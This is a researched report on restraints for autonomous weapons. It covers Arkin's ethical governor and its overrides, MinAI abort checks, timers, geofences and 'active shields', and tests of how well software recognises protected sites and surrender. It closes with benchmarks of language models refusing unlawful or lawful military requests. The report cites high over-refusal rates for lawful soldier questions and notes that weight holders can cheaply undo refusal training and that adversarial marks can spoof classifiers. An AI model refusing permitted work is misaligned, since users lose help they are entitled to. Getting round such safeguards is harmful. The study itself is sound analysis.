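Arkin didn't want robots to set aside the law of war on their own initiative. He and his colleagues reserve that decision for people facing what the philosopher Michael Walzer called an "imminent catastrophe". Their companion program, the "responsibility advisor", makes people accept responsibility explicitly. Before a mission, the operator must confirm that their training is up to date, read every obligation that could lead to an attack, and tick a box to accept each one. The program can also show how ethicists have judged similar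 missions.

During the mission, an operator could overrule the governor in either direction. Arkin described the first override to *Communications of the ACM* as a big red "don't shoot" button. The second would let the operator insist on an attack the robot had refused. The program would show the reason for the refusal, two people would have to sign off on the attack, and military lawyers would receive a message so they could review it afterwards. This is the "stop with recorded override" from the previous section, plus a second signature. The team built a prototype of the pre-mission part, but the override screen remained a concept.

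An override works by changing the field that marks each rule as active or inactive. Changing the permanent rules, which encode the law of war, requires special "two-key" permission. This is a sensible defence against one officer acting in anger, but a weaker one against a policy of changing the rules, since both keyholders work for the same armed force. Neither override works when jamming cuts the link.

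Some evidence suggests that people like the idea of a robot that can refuse orders. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), a report to the Army, describes an online survey in which 59 percent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. Two-thirds wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. However, the typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who had a degree, knew computers well and liked robots, and no respondent was relying on a robot for air support when answering.

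### Why Arkin expected robots to do better than soldiers

The case for building the governor rests on a comparison with human troops. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that a robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure what it is looking at. It feels no fear or anger. It may eventually see better than a soldier and combine information from more sources faster. Designers can also keep it from distorting new information to fit prior expectations, a human habit he thinks contributed to the Vincennes disaster. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their crimes, and its presence alone might deter some of them.

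He cites a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed American troops in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property needlessly. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Fifty-five percent of soldiers and 40 percent of Marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

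These figures are good evidence that soldiers, especially angry ones, need restraining, but they don't show how often a robot would attack the wrong person. Arkin's points about sensors and information are forecasts, and he lists the ability to tell combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems" still to be solved. Physical safety doesn't guarantee restraint either. The crew of a remotely piloted drone is in no danger, yet Arkin cites abuses involving Predator and Reaper drones and worries that distance makes killing easier.

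If the problem is that people in combat sometimes order or carry out terrible attacks, a check on the weapons they already use would address it more directly than a robot that chooses its own targets would.

### MinAI, a narrower brake

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz (2018) propose such a check, which they call "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, and contrast with Arkin's "maximally-just" governor. They ask why a missile with an advanced seeker shouldn't recognise a red cross and abort the strike.

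In this design, people choose the target and send its details to the weapon. As the weapon approaches, its software checks for anything on a short, hard-coded list: protected symbols, protected sites, signs of surrender, and people who are out of the fight. If it finds one that was not expected, it abandons the attack and follows a failsafe instruction. It cannot choose its own target, and it doesn't weigh civilian lives against military advantage.

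Galliott and Scholz argue that a more ambitious system would go wrong in this weighing, because complex rules can conflict and the software may resolve the conflict by killing someone. MinAI can only suppress an attack that people have already ordered. If it misses a red cross, the people under the cross are no worse off than they would be without the software, unless the software has made the targeting staff careless. A simple check may also better suit the small, cheap computers in disposable weapons.

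Galliott and Scholz hope to prevent some attacks that the list does not cover. One of their examples is a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses. The train carries no protected symbol, and the bridge may be a lawful target. To stop that attack, the software would have to either recognise a passenger train and judge that the deaths aboard outweighed the value of the bridge, or follow a blanket rule against hitting trains. MinAI is meant to avoid that kind of judgment, and a blanket rule would need another entry on the list.

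#### An enemy who paints a red cross on the roof

Galliott and Scholz respond to the objection that fighters will hide behind protected signs. They argue that this is perfidy, which the law of war already forbids, and that faking a red cross may backfire because the symbol is designed to be conspicuous. Surveillance can find it, and an armed force can ask the Red Cross whether it has a hospital there.

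Their main safeguard is that the weapon aborts only for "unexpected" symbols. If staff know about a red cross on a roof and have concluded that it is false, they can record this during targeting, and the weapon will not abort when it detects the symbol. If the enemy paints the cross after launch, the weapon aborts and logs the event for review. The attacker loses a shot and some time, which matters far more when the target is a rocket launcher about to fire than when it is a warehouse.

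The same safeguard limits what MinAI can prevent. A commander who mistakes a hospital for an enemy headquarters will mark its red cross as expected, and so will one who knows it is a hospital and doesn't care. MinAI could therefore stop a strike on a clinic that nobody had noticed, but not if the commander had chosen the building as a target.

An enemy could also attack the recognition software. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers made a classifier misread a stop sign as a 45-mph speed sign every time by adding marks that looked like wear and tear. Someone might use the same method to paint a red cross that only a missile's seeker would detect, or to stop the seeker from detecting a real one. A second team found that the trick failed against detectors, which must first locate the sign in a whole scene, whereas the first team had given its classifier cropped pictures.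 Galliott and Scholz find this somewhat reassuring but accept that the question needs more research.

They also want governments to share MinAI code and images openly, so that poorer countries can afford it and outsiders can find its weaknesses. But enemies could look for those weaknesses too. Openness often works well in ordinary computer security because the owner can fix a flaw quickly, but a missile may sit in a warehouse for years without an update.

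### From the simulator to real machines

MinAI was a concept, and Galliott and Scholz reported no trial of it. Other groups had already tested related ideas, which Arkin described in a chapter for UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office. The US Naval Postgraduate School developed checks for undersea drones and tested whether a drone could complete a search while avoiding off-limits areas. British researchers used formal verification, which checks a program's behaviour mathematically, on software for unmanned civilian aircraft. A group in Bristol gave two small humanoid robots an extra layer of software that predicted the consequences of their actions. Arkin's own laboratory adapted the governor for a robot that intervenes when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a carer go wrong.

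These projects took the idea beyond Arkin's simulator, but they involved searching, flying and caring rather than deciding whether to shoot someone. Formal verification also shares the governor's main assumption, that the program's information is correct. It can show only that the program will choose the best available plan given that information. Arkin judged in 2017 that battlefield use was "likely a decade or two away", or between 2027 and 2037.

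### Clocks, maps and keys

The undersea test suggests that keeping a drone out of an area is an easier kind of restraint, because the drone has to determine its own location but doesn't have to recognize civilians.

A timer, which needs only a clock, can disarm the weapon, send it home or destroy it after a set period. This also limits how far away the weapon can attack. A drone that flies at 120 km/h and disarms itself after 20 minutes cannot attack anything more than 40 km from its launch point in still air. Some landmines also destroy or deactivate themselves after a fixed time so that they don't kill people years later. The explosion from self-destruction may injure anyone nearby. Deactivation avoids the blast but leaves explosives on the ground.

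A geofence is a boundary stored in a weapon's software to prevent attacks outside a permitted area or inside a forbidden one. The marked zones in Arkin's simulation were a geofence. Galliott and Scholz suggest loading the positions of hospitals, schools and religious sites into weapons, but this data would omit a field hospital that opened after it was loaded. A geofence also depends on an accurate reading of the weapon's position, and an enemy can use false signals to make a satellite receiver give the wrong one.

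Some locks control who may use a weapon, whatever the target. Permissive action links, for example, prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. They are a rare case of armed forces accepting a strong built-in restraint on their most important weapons. But they restrain only individuals, since the government that holds the codes can still launch.

| Restraint | What it must know | What it cannot catch |
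|---|---|---|
| Timer | How much time has passed | A wrong target hit before time runs out |
| Geofence | The weapon's position | A civilian inside the permitted area |
| Code lock | Whether the code is valid | An unlawful attack by someone with the code |
| MinAI | Whether a listed sign, site or surrender is in view | Unmarked civilians, or a protected site that staff marked as expected |
| Ethical governor | The target's identity and surroundings, the likely harm and the mission's rules | An attack that rests on a false input or a bad rule |

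Simpler restraints are more dependable because they do less. A 20-minute timer will nearly always stop a drone after 20 minutes, but it won't react if an ambulance drives into view after two. This helps explain why the ICRC doesn't accept self-deactivation alone as a sufficient precaution. It also helps explain why US policy still relies on commanders to choose good limits of time and area, even though it requires an autonomous weapon to end an engagement or consult its operator if it can't stay within them.

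### Weapons that can only answer an attack

The force that these designs restrain also controls all of them, so it can change the timer, redraw the map or switch off a rule. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026), researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider what it would take for a state to give up that power. They are concerned about a future in which other governments fear that highly capable AI would let the United States threaten their survival, and a frightened rival might attack first. They look for ways the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use such an advantage to destroy them.

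One such design is the "active shield", an idea from a 1987 book by the engineer Eric Drexler. An active shield is a weapon whose built-in constraints limit or prevent its offensive use. The strictest version can fire only in response to an adversary's aggression, so it cannot take part in a first strike. This wouldn't necessarily protect civilians, since a shield could respond to a real attack by hitting a hospital. It is meant to reassure rivals, which works only if they can confirm that the constraint exists.

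Patell and Guest therefore require more than a working lock. Rivals must be able to verify that each weapon has the lock, that its owner can't tamper with it, and that the owner isn't building replacements without it. Shielded weapons must also make up a large enough share of the arsenal, because a state with a thousand shielded missiles and a thousand ordinary ones could attack with the ordinary ones.

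Confirming that no unrestricted replacements exist is probably the hardest part. Inspectors can examine a missile they know about, but ruling out hidden ones could mean searching factories and depots across a continent. Even examining a known missile is difficult, because a rival given enough access to be convinced that the lock works might also learn how to defeat the weapon.

Another problem is that the owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Patell and Guest make this point about AI models trained to refuse certain requests. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo that training, so a state would have to prove that nobody had altered the model since the last check. Recognition software in weapons poses a similar problem because it needs frequent retraining, and locking it against changes would also prevent those updates.

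The shield must also correctly detect whether an attack has happened, even though both sides have reasons to deceive it. Its owner might fake an incoming attack to unlock the weapons for a first strike, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Patell and Guest expect this to complicate negotiations too, because each government would push for criteria that it secretly knew how to fool. They think a geofence would be easier to agree on. For example, a Minuteman III nuclear missile could disable itself on entering an adversary's airspace, which would require it to determine its location but not who had started the war.

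They also consider the reverse arrangement, "automatic degradation", in which a first strike by the United States would trigger damage to its own assets, for instance by cutting power to important military data centres. This would give a rival an incentive to fake evidence of an American attack. An emergency cancel switch would protect against a false alarm, but a government that had struck first could also use it to avoid the damage.

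Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and they aren't sure it should. But they suggest an imperfect shield might be worth having, because a rival may be less tempted to attack if an American first strike would probably fail while a defensive response would probably succeed.

Arkin's governor and MinAI would both fail the tamper-proof condition, largely by design. Arkin wanted commanders to be able to override a rule in an emergency, and Galliott and Scholz wanted targeting staff to be able to discount a fake red cross. Those choices are reasonable for catching mistakes by people who are trying to follow the law. But to bind a government that may later want to break the law, the restraint must be one the government can't remove, which also prevents the government from quickly correcting it if it starts blocking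 attacks it should allow.

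## Tests of whether software recognises what must not be attacked

A restraint that spares ambulances or surrendering soldiers has to recognise them, whereas a timer needs only a clock. Researchers regularly publish tests of software that identifies military targets, but tests of whether software recognises what it should spare are much harder to find. A limited search found no published error rates for recognising protected emblems, ambulances, hospitals, wounded people or surrender, or for telling civilians from fighters. Armed forces and manufacturers may have such results, since the law requires states to test new weapons. The public evidence consists of tests on related problems, a few demonstrations and a lot of argument.

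### Tests on military targets

A drone rarely gets a clear, complete view of a vehicle. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tests several versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions and can therefore sort images into classes without special training on those classes. That suits armed forces, which have few labelled pictures. But CLIP was trained mostly on high-quality internet images, and researchers knew little about how well it works in smoke or bad weather, or when a vehicle is half hidden.

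The team covered part of each picture in a set showing 18 classes of military vehicle. Some covers were solid, such as a black bar, while others were scattered like rain or snow. The team scored each model on pictures ranging from lightly to heavily covered, so a model that fails on lightly covered pictures scores worse than one that fails only when most of the vehicle is hidden. A test of restraint could use the same method on ambulances half hidden behind a wall. This test used military vehicles, so it doesn't measure how often a model would mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier.

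*SAMChat* (2025) does include civilian places. Its dataset has 318 satellite images of 129 surface-to-air missile sites, which an expert in military imagery checked. The researchers added 100 images of civilian areas to test whether their model would wrongly label them military, the mistake that matters most for restraint. But 100 images are too few to show that such mistakes are rare. A model that mislabels 3 percent of civilian areas would still make no errors on 100 images about one time in twenty. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 civilian images and no mistakes. They would also need to test harder cases, such as distinguishing a hospital from a headquarters, which look more alike than a housing estate and a missile site.

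General-purpose models can describe a whole scene instead of only naming an object. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared 13 of them. On one dataset, three commercial models used over the internet (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) scored between 55 and 65. Downloadable models scored between 11 and 58, apart from CLIP, the baseline, which scored between 5 and 11. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised nearly all the scores. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. The gap between the two groups still matters for restraint, because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only a model stored on board.

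None of these tests shows how recognition of protected people and objects changes with altitude, weather, battle damage or camouflage, but there are reasons to expect large changes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes "brittleness", a rapid fall in performance outside the conditions in a model's training data, sometimes because of differences a person would consider irrelevant. Its scenarios, which are illustrations rather than measurements, include a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and one trained on many landscapes that underperforms in the tropics because its engineers tested and adjusted it only in temperate Europe.

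Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, adds that conditions can change within an hour. A sandstorm may start, snow may dazzle an optical sensor, or thick foliage may mask a target's heat. He concludes that no weapon has a single reliability score, because reliability depends on the place, the weather and the people using it. A commander who hears that a drone recognises ambulances 95 percent of the time would need to ask where, in what weather and from what height that figure was measured.

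### Red crosses and radio beacons

The red cross should be the easiest protected thing to recognise, because its shape and colour are fixed. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a standard object detector marking red crosses on hospital tents and trucks. The example makes recognition plausible but doesn't show how often it would fail.

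Some failures would come from poor visibility or the type of sensor rather than the software. Dust, cloud and darkness can hide an emblem. Many armed forces also use infrared sensors, which register heat, and a red cross on a white roof may not stand out in their images.

People miss emblems too. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were casualties. Some followed from a deliberate decision that the military gain outweighed the harm, but the vast majority happened because attackers overlooked signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. Even imperfect software could prevent some of these deaths.

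A different approach is to make protected places easier for machines to detect. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, propose that hospitals broadcast a radar signal. An approaching weapon would locate the source of the signal and look up that position in a database of protected sites. It would then send a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital and abort if the tag replied. The extra steps make a fake hospital harder to create, but they give the system more ways to fail. A jammed weapon could not consult the database. It also could not ask a person, which Hinck and colleagues suggest doing when the answer is unclear.

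Wounded soldiers and mobile medics can't carry radar transmitters. For them, Hinck and colleagues suggest putting a tag in every portable firearm in the world and treating anyone without a tag as protected. This would require every manufacturer to cooperate and every existing gun to be refitted. A fighter could also gain protection by removing the tag.

### What a camera cannot show

Even a perfect detector would report only what is visible, and the law often depends on something else.

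| What a camera might show | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|
| A red cross on a roof | Whether the building is a hospital or fighters are misusing the sign |
| A person lying still | Whether the person is too badly hurt to fight or is waiting in ambush |
| A person with raised hands | Whether the person has stopped fighting |
| A person on a phone near the front | Whether the person is directing mortar fire |
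| Three civilians beside a military truck | Whether their deaths would be excessive compared with the value of destroying the truck |

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Wood points out that a wounded soldier is protected only if the injury leaves them unable to fight back and they are not doing anything hostile. The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so it expects more of an infantryman who can look into a trench and hear screams than of a pilot flying over it. A drone might fly closer than the pilot and still detect only a shape on the ground.

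Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities are even harder to recognise. A lookout, a porter carrying supplies to a combat unit and someone planting a roadside bomb may all be lawful targets while they are doing it, but all can look like ordinary civilians. For wars in which fighters wear no uniform, Wood suggests that the software treat everyone as a civilian unless it sees that a person is armed and is using the weapon in a way that permits an attack, for instance by pointing it at friendly troops. The software would then judge visible objects and movements instead of a person's role. This cautious rule would spare many people whom the law permits soldiers to attack, which is better than attacking people whom the law protects, but the software would still have to distinguish weapons from ordinary tools, such as a rifle from a spade.

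Proportionality has no such substitute, because no camera can show how much destroying the truck would matter to the rest of the battle.

### Recognising surrender

*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) was the first long treatment of surrender in the debate over autonomous weapons. Sparrow, a philosopher, assumes that software can already tell military targets from civilian ones in some settings, but argues that it may still attack soldiers who are surrendering.

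Part of the difficulty is perception, because software that can find a soldier in a picture must also detect that the soldier has dropped a weapon, left cover and raised both hands. Sparrow thought in 2015 that the best systems were not capable of reliable recognition from a moving machine, in natural light and across many environments. Computer vision has improved a great deal since, so this part of his case is now weaker.

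His other argument is about intention. Signals of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, and the two sides may not share them. Some signals are also false. If a drone spared everyone who raised their hands, soldiers could raise them whenever it appeared and pick up their rifles when it left. This would be perfidy, but a drone that couldn't transmit or keep its video would leave no evidence of it. Sparrow also sees a problem with honest surrenders, because a drone can't take prisoners. If no troops arrive to do so, the people who surrendered may be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. Commanders who saw this might start treating every surrender to a drone as a trick.

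Wood replies that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender. The soldier must make the signal clear, and the attacker doesn't have to guess the soldier's intentions. This is a good answer for software that only stops attacks, because it could abort whenever it detected raised hands, without judging sincerity. But enemy soldiers could then trigger false stops whenever they liked.

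Wood gives little evidence for his further claim that machines can reliably recognise these gestures. He cites two reports from 2015 about South Korean sentry guns, whose makers or observers claimed that the guns recognised several signs of surrender, and he gives no error rates.

A small civilian demonstration shows how much the viewing angle can matter. *Conceptual Design of Human-Drone Communication in Collaborative Environments* (2020) describes software that reads a person's arm signals as seen from a drone. With the drone five metres up and three metres away, the software recognised a "No" signal in under 40 milliseconds, both from straight ahead and from 65 degrees to the side. From some other angles, it couldn't read the signal or determine which way the drone should fly for a better view. The person was cooperating, stood close by and had no reason to deceive.

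Sparrow thinks surrender is easier to recognise in some kinds of warfare. Tank crews typically surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out onto the vehicle. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag, and warships use flags and lights. Surrender is hardest to recognise among infantry in a town or jungle. His preferred remedy is to limit autonomous weapons to settings where the signals are clear or surrender hardly arises, though this would exclude them from much of land warfare.

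He is less hopeful about "surrender beacons", devices that would broadcast an agreed signal. Ships and tanks could carry them, but he doubts that every infantry unit would, let alone every militia. If the beacon became the only recognised way to surrender to a machine, a soldier whose beacon was broken couldn't surrender to one.

The need to recognise surrender also grows the longer a weapon operates without a human checking its targets. Sparrow gives the example of a torpedo, which may run for up to forty minutes. If the target ship surrenders in that time, its destruction is a tragedy, but the person who fired has done nothing wrong, because the ship was a lawful target at launch. Sparrow calls this a "tight leash". An undersea drone that hunts for ships across a wide area is on a "long leash", and nobody has checked whether the ship it finds has surrendered.

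### Why accurate software can be wrong most of the time it stops an attack

Suppose engineers solved most of these problems, so that the software in the earlier invented example caught 95 percent of unlawful attacks instead of 90. As before, 20 of 1,000 planned attacks are unlawful, and the software wrongly stops 5 percent of the lawful ones.

| | Good conditions | Bad conditions | Good conditions, half of attacks unlawful |
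|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful attacks | 20 | 20 | 500 |
| Share of them that the software catches | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| Right stops | 19 | 12 | 475 |
| Missed stops | 1 | 8 | 25 |
| False stops | 49 | 49 | 25 |
| Share of all stops that are right | 28% | 20% | 95% |

In good conditions the software makes 68 stops, and only 19 of them are right. Lawful attacks outnumber unlawful ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly stopping a small percentage of the lawful attacks produces more stops than catching nearly all of the unlawful ones. The share of stops that are right is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of attacks that are unlawful, *d* is the share of unlawful attacks that the software stops, and *f* is the share of lawful attacks that it stops.

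Even if the software caught all 20 unlawful attacks, the share of its stops that were correct would rise only from 28 to 29 percent. To make half of its stops correct, engineers would have to cut the false-stop rate from 5 percent to about 2 percent. For nine in ten to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.2 percent, or two false stops in 980 lawful attacks.

In the last column, half of the test cases are unlawful attacks, and the same software is right 95 percent of the times it stops an attack. A developer could report that figure honestly and still mislead crews, who would find that most stops in the field were mistakes because unlawful attacks are much rarer there.

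When dust or snow reduces detection to 60 percent, missed stops rise from 1 to 8, but total stops fall only from 68 to 61. A crew would have trouble noticing the change, because a missed stop looks the same on the screen as a lawful attack. The example assumes that the false-stop rate stays at 5 percent in those conditions, which is probably optimistic.

### How good is good enough?

Sparrow describes three standards that a machine might have to meet in recognising surrender. The first is the performance of actual soldiers, including careless ones. The second is the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort. The third is near-perfection, on the ground that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked and that machines have no obvious upper limit on performance. Someone who cares mainly about reducing deaths should accept the lowest standard, because any machine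 that beats real soldiers saves lives. Sparrow doesn't choose between them, and he is discussing ethics rather than law.

Wood argues that critics of autonomous weapons demand that the weapon itself distinguish soldiers from civilians, which the law does not require. The principle of distinction governs attacks and binds the people who carry them out. A bomb can't distinguish a soldier from a cleaner, yet bombs are lawful when people aim them at military targets and take the required precautions.

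Wood's main example is a hypothetical enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that if the attack is otherwise lawful, the attacker should normally use the drone, since it kills fewer civilians.

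One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood answers, much as Heller does, that the drone is not an agent, so the attack is the commander's. The commander directs either weapon at the command centre, knowing roughly what it will do.

Wood is right that a weapon with imperfect recognition can be the more humane choice, at least when the alternative is a bomb. His case would be weaker if the alternative were soldiers who can tell a mop from a rifle. The commander in his example also knows how many civilians the drone is likely to kill, which requires the kind of error rate that is missing from the public tests. And lawful use doesn't require reliable restraint, since a commander may lawfully use a drone that fails to spare some of the civilians in a building.

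Wood's example involves one drone and one building. An armed force would install the same software on thousands of drones, and their mistakes would not be independent. In the invented example, the software misses one unlawful attack in 20 on average. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing four or more out of 20 unlawful attacks would be less than 2 percent. Now suppose all 20 are attacks on ambulances in a new colour scheme, and there is a 5 percent chance that the software can't recognise the scheme. The average is still one miss in 20, but there is a 5 percent chance that the drones will hit all 20 ambulances.

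A second check also helps less if it makes the same errors as the first. Two independent checks that each miss 5 percent of unlawful attacks would together miss only 0.25 percent. If both use the same recognition model, they may still miss 5 percent. A safeguard such as MinAI would therefore add little if it used the same model that had mistaken the ambulance for a truck.

Human errors can be shared too, as when several crews receive the same faulty intelligence. But with software, engineers can copy a correction to every drone, just as they copied the mistake. Commanders can also plan around a known weakness. Wood gives the example of missiles that home in on the strongest radio source, whether military or civilian. Commanders know this, so they can avoid using the missiles near civilian transmitters.

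The danger is greatest when nobody knows about the weakness. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that failures of modern AI models can be difficult to detect, partly because people can't fully inspect how a model reaches its output. If the drones send back no pictures, their owners may not learn that the software fails to recognise the new ambulances until someone on the ground reports the deaths.

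## Experiments with language models: refusing requests and advising in simulated crises

A general-purpose language model could restrain a military operation by refusing to help with an unlawful attack, or by advising a commander or a government to hold back. Unlike a drone's recognition software, which has to find objects such as an ambulance in a picture, the language model relies only on its user's description.

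A model may be good at refusing harmful requests but bad at advising in a simulated crisis, or the reverse. For example, it might refuse every request to bomb a hospital and still recommend invading a neighbouring country, since an invasion plan need not mention a hospital. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, complains that companies set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe to sell leave out international law and military decision support. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from academics, and some from a supplier of military software.

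### Requests that openly break the law of war

Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, tested eight leading models with requests that explicitly violate international humanitarian law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which discusses the results, reports that the 322 prompts included requests for advice on targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, and the best, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o, refused more than 98 percent. A model with a 90 percent refusal rate would have failed to refuse about 32 of the 322 prompts, and one with a 98 percent rate about six.

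Some models refused in a few words, while others explained which rule the request would break. An explanation is more useful to an armed force because an officer who knows the reason for a refusal can correct either the plan or the model's misunderstanding of it.

These scores are good, but the test is easy because the requests resemble "manifestly unlawful" orders, and someone planning an unlawful strike is unlikely to describe it so openly. They might ask for the best approach to a building at a certain time of day, and the model would have no way to detect that the building is a school. *The Law-Following AI Framework* makes a similar reservation and adds that the refusals are not guaranteed to persist through a long conversation, against a user trying to get round them, or when the model is acting largely by itself.

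A high score on such a test could also reflect a general reluctance to answer rather than good judgment, since a model that refused every military question would have scored 100 percent.

### Lawful questions that models refuse

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) at EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes language models for military use, looked for the opposite error in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might commonly ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. The team put the questions to 31 public models and three of the company's own, and separately counted refusals, deflections (vague answers or changes of subject) and blank responses.

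The team also had three language models write variations on the veterans' questions and kept the 1,500 that the models rated best. The table shows some results for both sets.

| Model | Answered, veterans' questions | Refused, veterans' questions | Refused, variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 8.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 33.0% |
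| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 29.3% |
| GPT 4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% | 52.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 80.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 83.5% |

No public model answered more than two-thirds of the veterans' questions, and several answered almost none. But the veterans chose questions likely to provoke a refusal, so these refusal rates are not the false-stop rates a headquarters would see on an ordinary day. For example, if one in twenty of its questions resembled the veterans', and the model refused 95 percent of those and answered everything else, it would refuse a little under 5 percent of all questions.

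EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models refuse too often. But its own model, EdgeRunner 20B, did no better at first. It refused 96.7 percent of the veterans' questions, even though the company had already adapted it for military work.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military test, found hardly any refusals. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused nine questions, or 1.7 percent, and Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six. GPT-5 Mini averaged 94.3 percent correct answers, so it must have answered nearly everything, yet it refused 94.7 percent of the veterans' questions. This is probably because the *ARMOR 2025* questions cover matters such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees, whereas FitzGerald and colleagues were looking for questions about violence, terrorism and military technology. A refusal rate therefore depends as much on the questions as on the model.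 *ARMOR 2025* also warns that the few refusals tended to be on questions with serious consequences, when a soldier would most need an answer.

Settings matter too. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6 percent of the veterans' questions when it answered immediately, and 83.3 percent when it reasoned first.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found that four small models became more likely to refuse harmless requests when the user claimed some authority that the model couldn't check. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. The study concerned criminal law, and it only predicts that military users would have the same trouble. If they did, an officer who tried to overcome a refusal by explaining who was asking could make the model more likely to refuse, and two allied armies using the same model in different languages would get different amounts of restraint from it.

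A model could score well on Mavi and colleagues' prompts by refusing everything, or on the veterans' questions by answering everything, even a request to plan a massacre. An armed force would therefore need to run both tests on the same model, with the same settings and in the same language, to learn how many lawful questions the model refuses for each unlawful one it refuses.

### Whether refusals reflect the law

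A model can also propose breaking the law when no one has asked it to, for example by including the shelling of a hospital in a plan to take a town. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for this with 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The scenarios involved human shields, cultural sites, hospitals beside military targets and other legal difficulties. Three military lawyers turned the law into checklists, which a panel of AI models used to judge each plan.

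Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 92 percent of the legal constraints, GPT-5.4 Pro with 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 85 percent. Three large downloadable models complied with between 76 and 82 percent, and three models small enough to run on a laptop with between 31 and 39 percent. Models that named more of the relevant constraints also complied with more of them, so Li and colleagues think most violations came from failing to notice a rule rather than disregarding it. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 percent. The commercial models tended to misjudge proportionality in complicated cases, while the small models often approved strikes on hospitals without showing any sign that they recognized what a hospital was.

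The models also refused some of the 136 scenarios outright. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 25, Gemini 14 and Claude 11. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal is "completely decoupled" from compliance, but their figures don't support a claim that strong. Across all nine models, those that refused more also tended to comply more (the correlation is about 0.7), largely because the small models rarely did either. Their main example, that Gemini refused more often than Claude but complied less, depends on a difference of three refusals.

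The geographical evidence is better. The commercial models all refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence and the legal problems were comparable. A legal check would have treated the two alike, so the models seem to have been reacting to a politically sensitive subject.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact scores. Li and colleagues date their tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.4 until March. The three judges (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also among the models tested. Two of them ranked first and second, and the third ranked first among the downloadable models. They may have been the best, but the rankings would be more convincing if the judges had not been tested themselves. But the gap between large and small models is too wide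 for biased judging to explain easily.

That gap matters most for weapons, since a drone that has lost its link would have to rely on a small model on board. Engineers often compress such models further by storing their internal numbers less precisely. In *WARBENCH*, the heaviest compression cut legal compliance from 31 to 7.5 percent for one small model and from 35 to 12 percent for another. The small models were also slow, taking about 30 seconds per decision on a powerful gaming laptop when uncompressed. Even after compression, they met a five-second limit in fewer than 15 percent of scenarios.

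*WARBENCH* found that reasoning at length before answering reduced legal violations. However, the Grok result suggests that the same setting can also lead to more refusals of lawful questions, and it takes more time.

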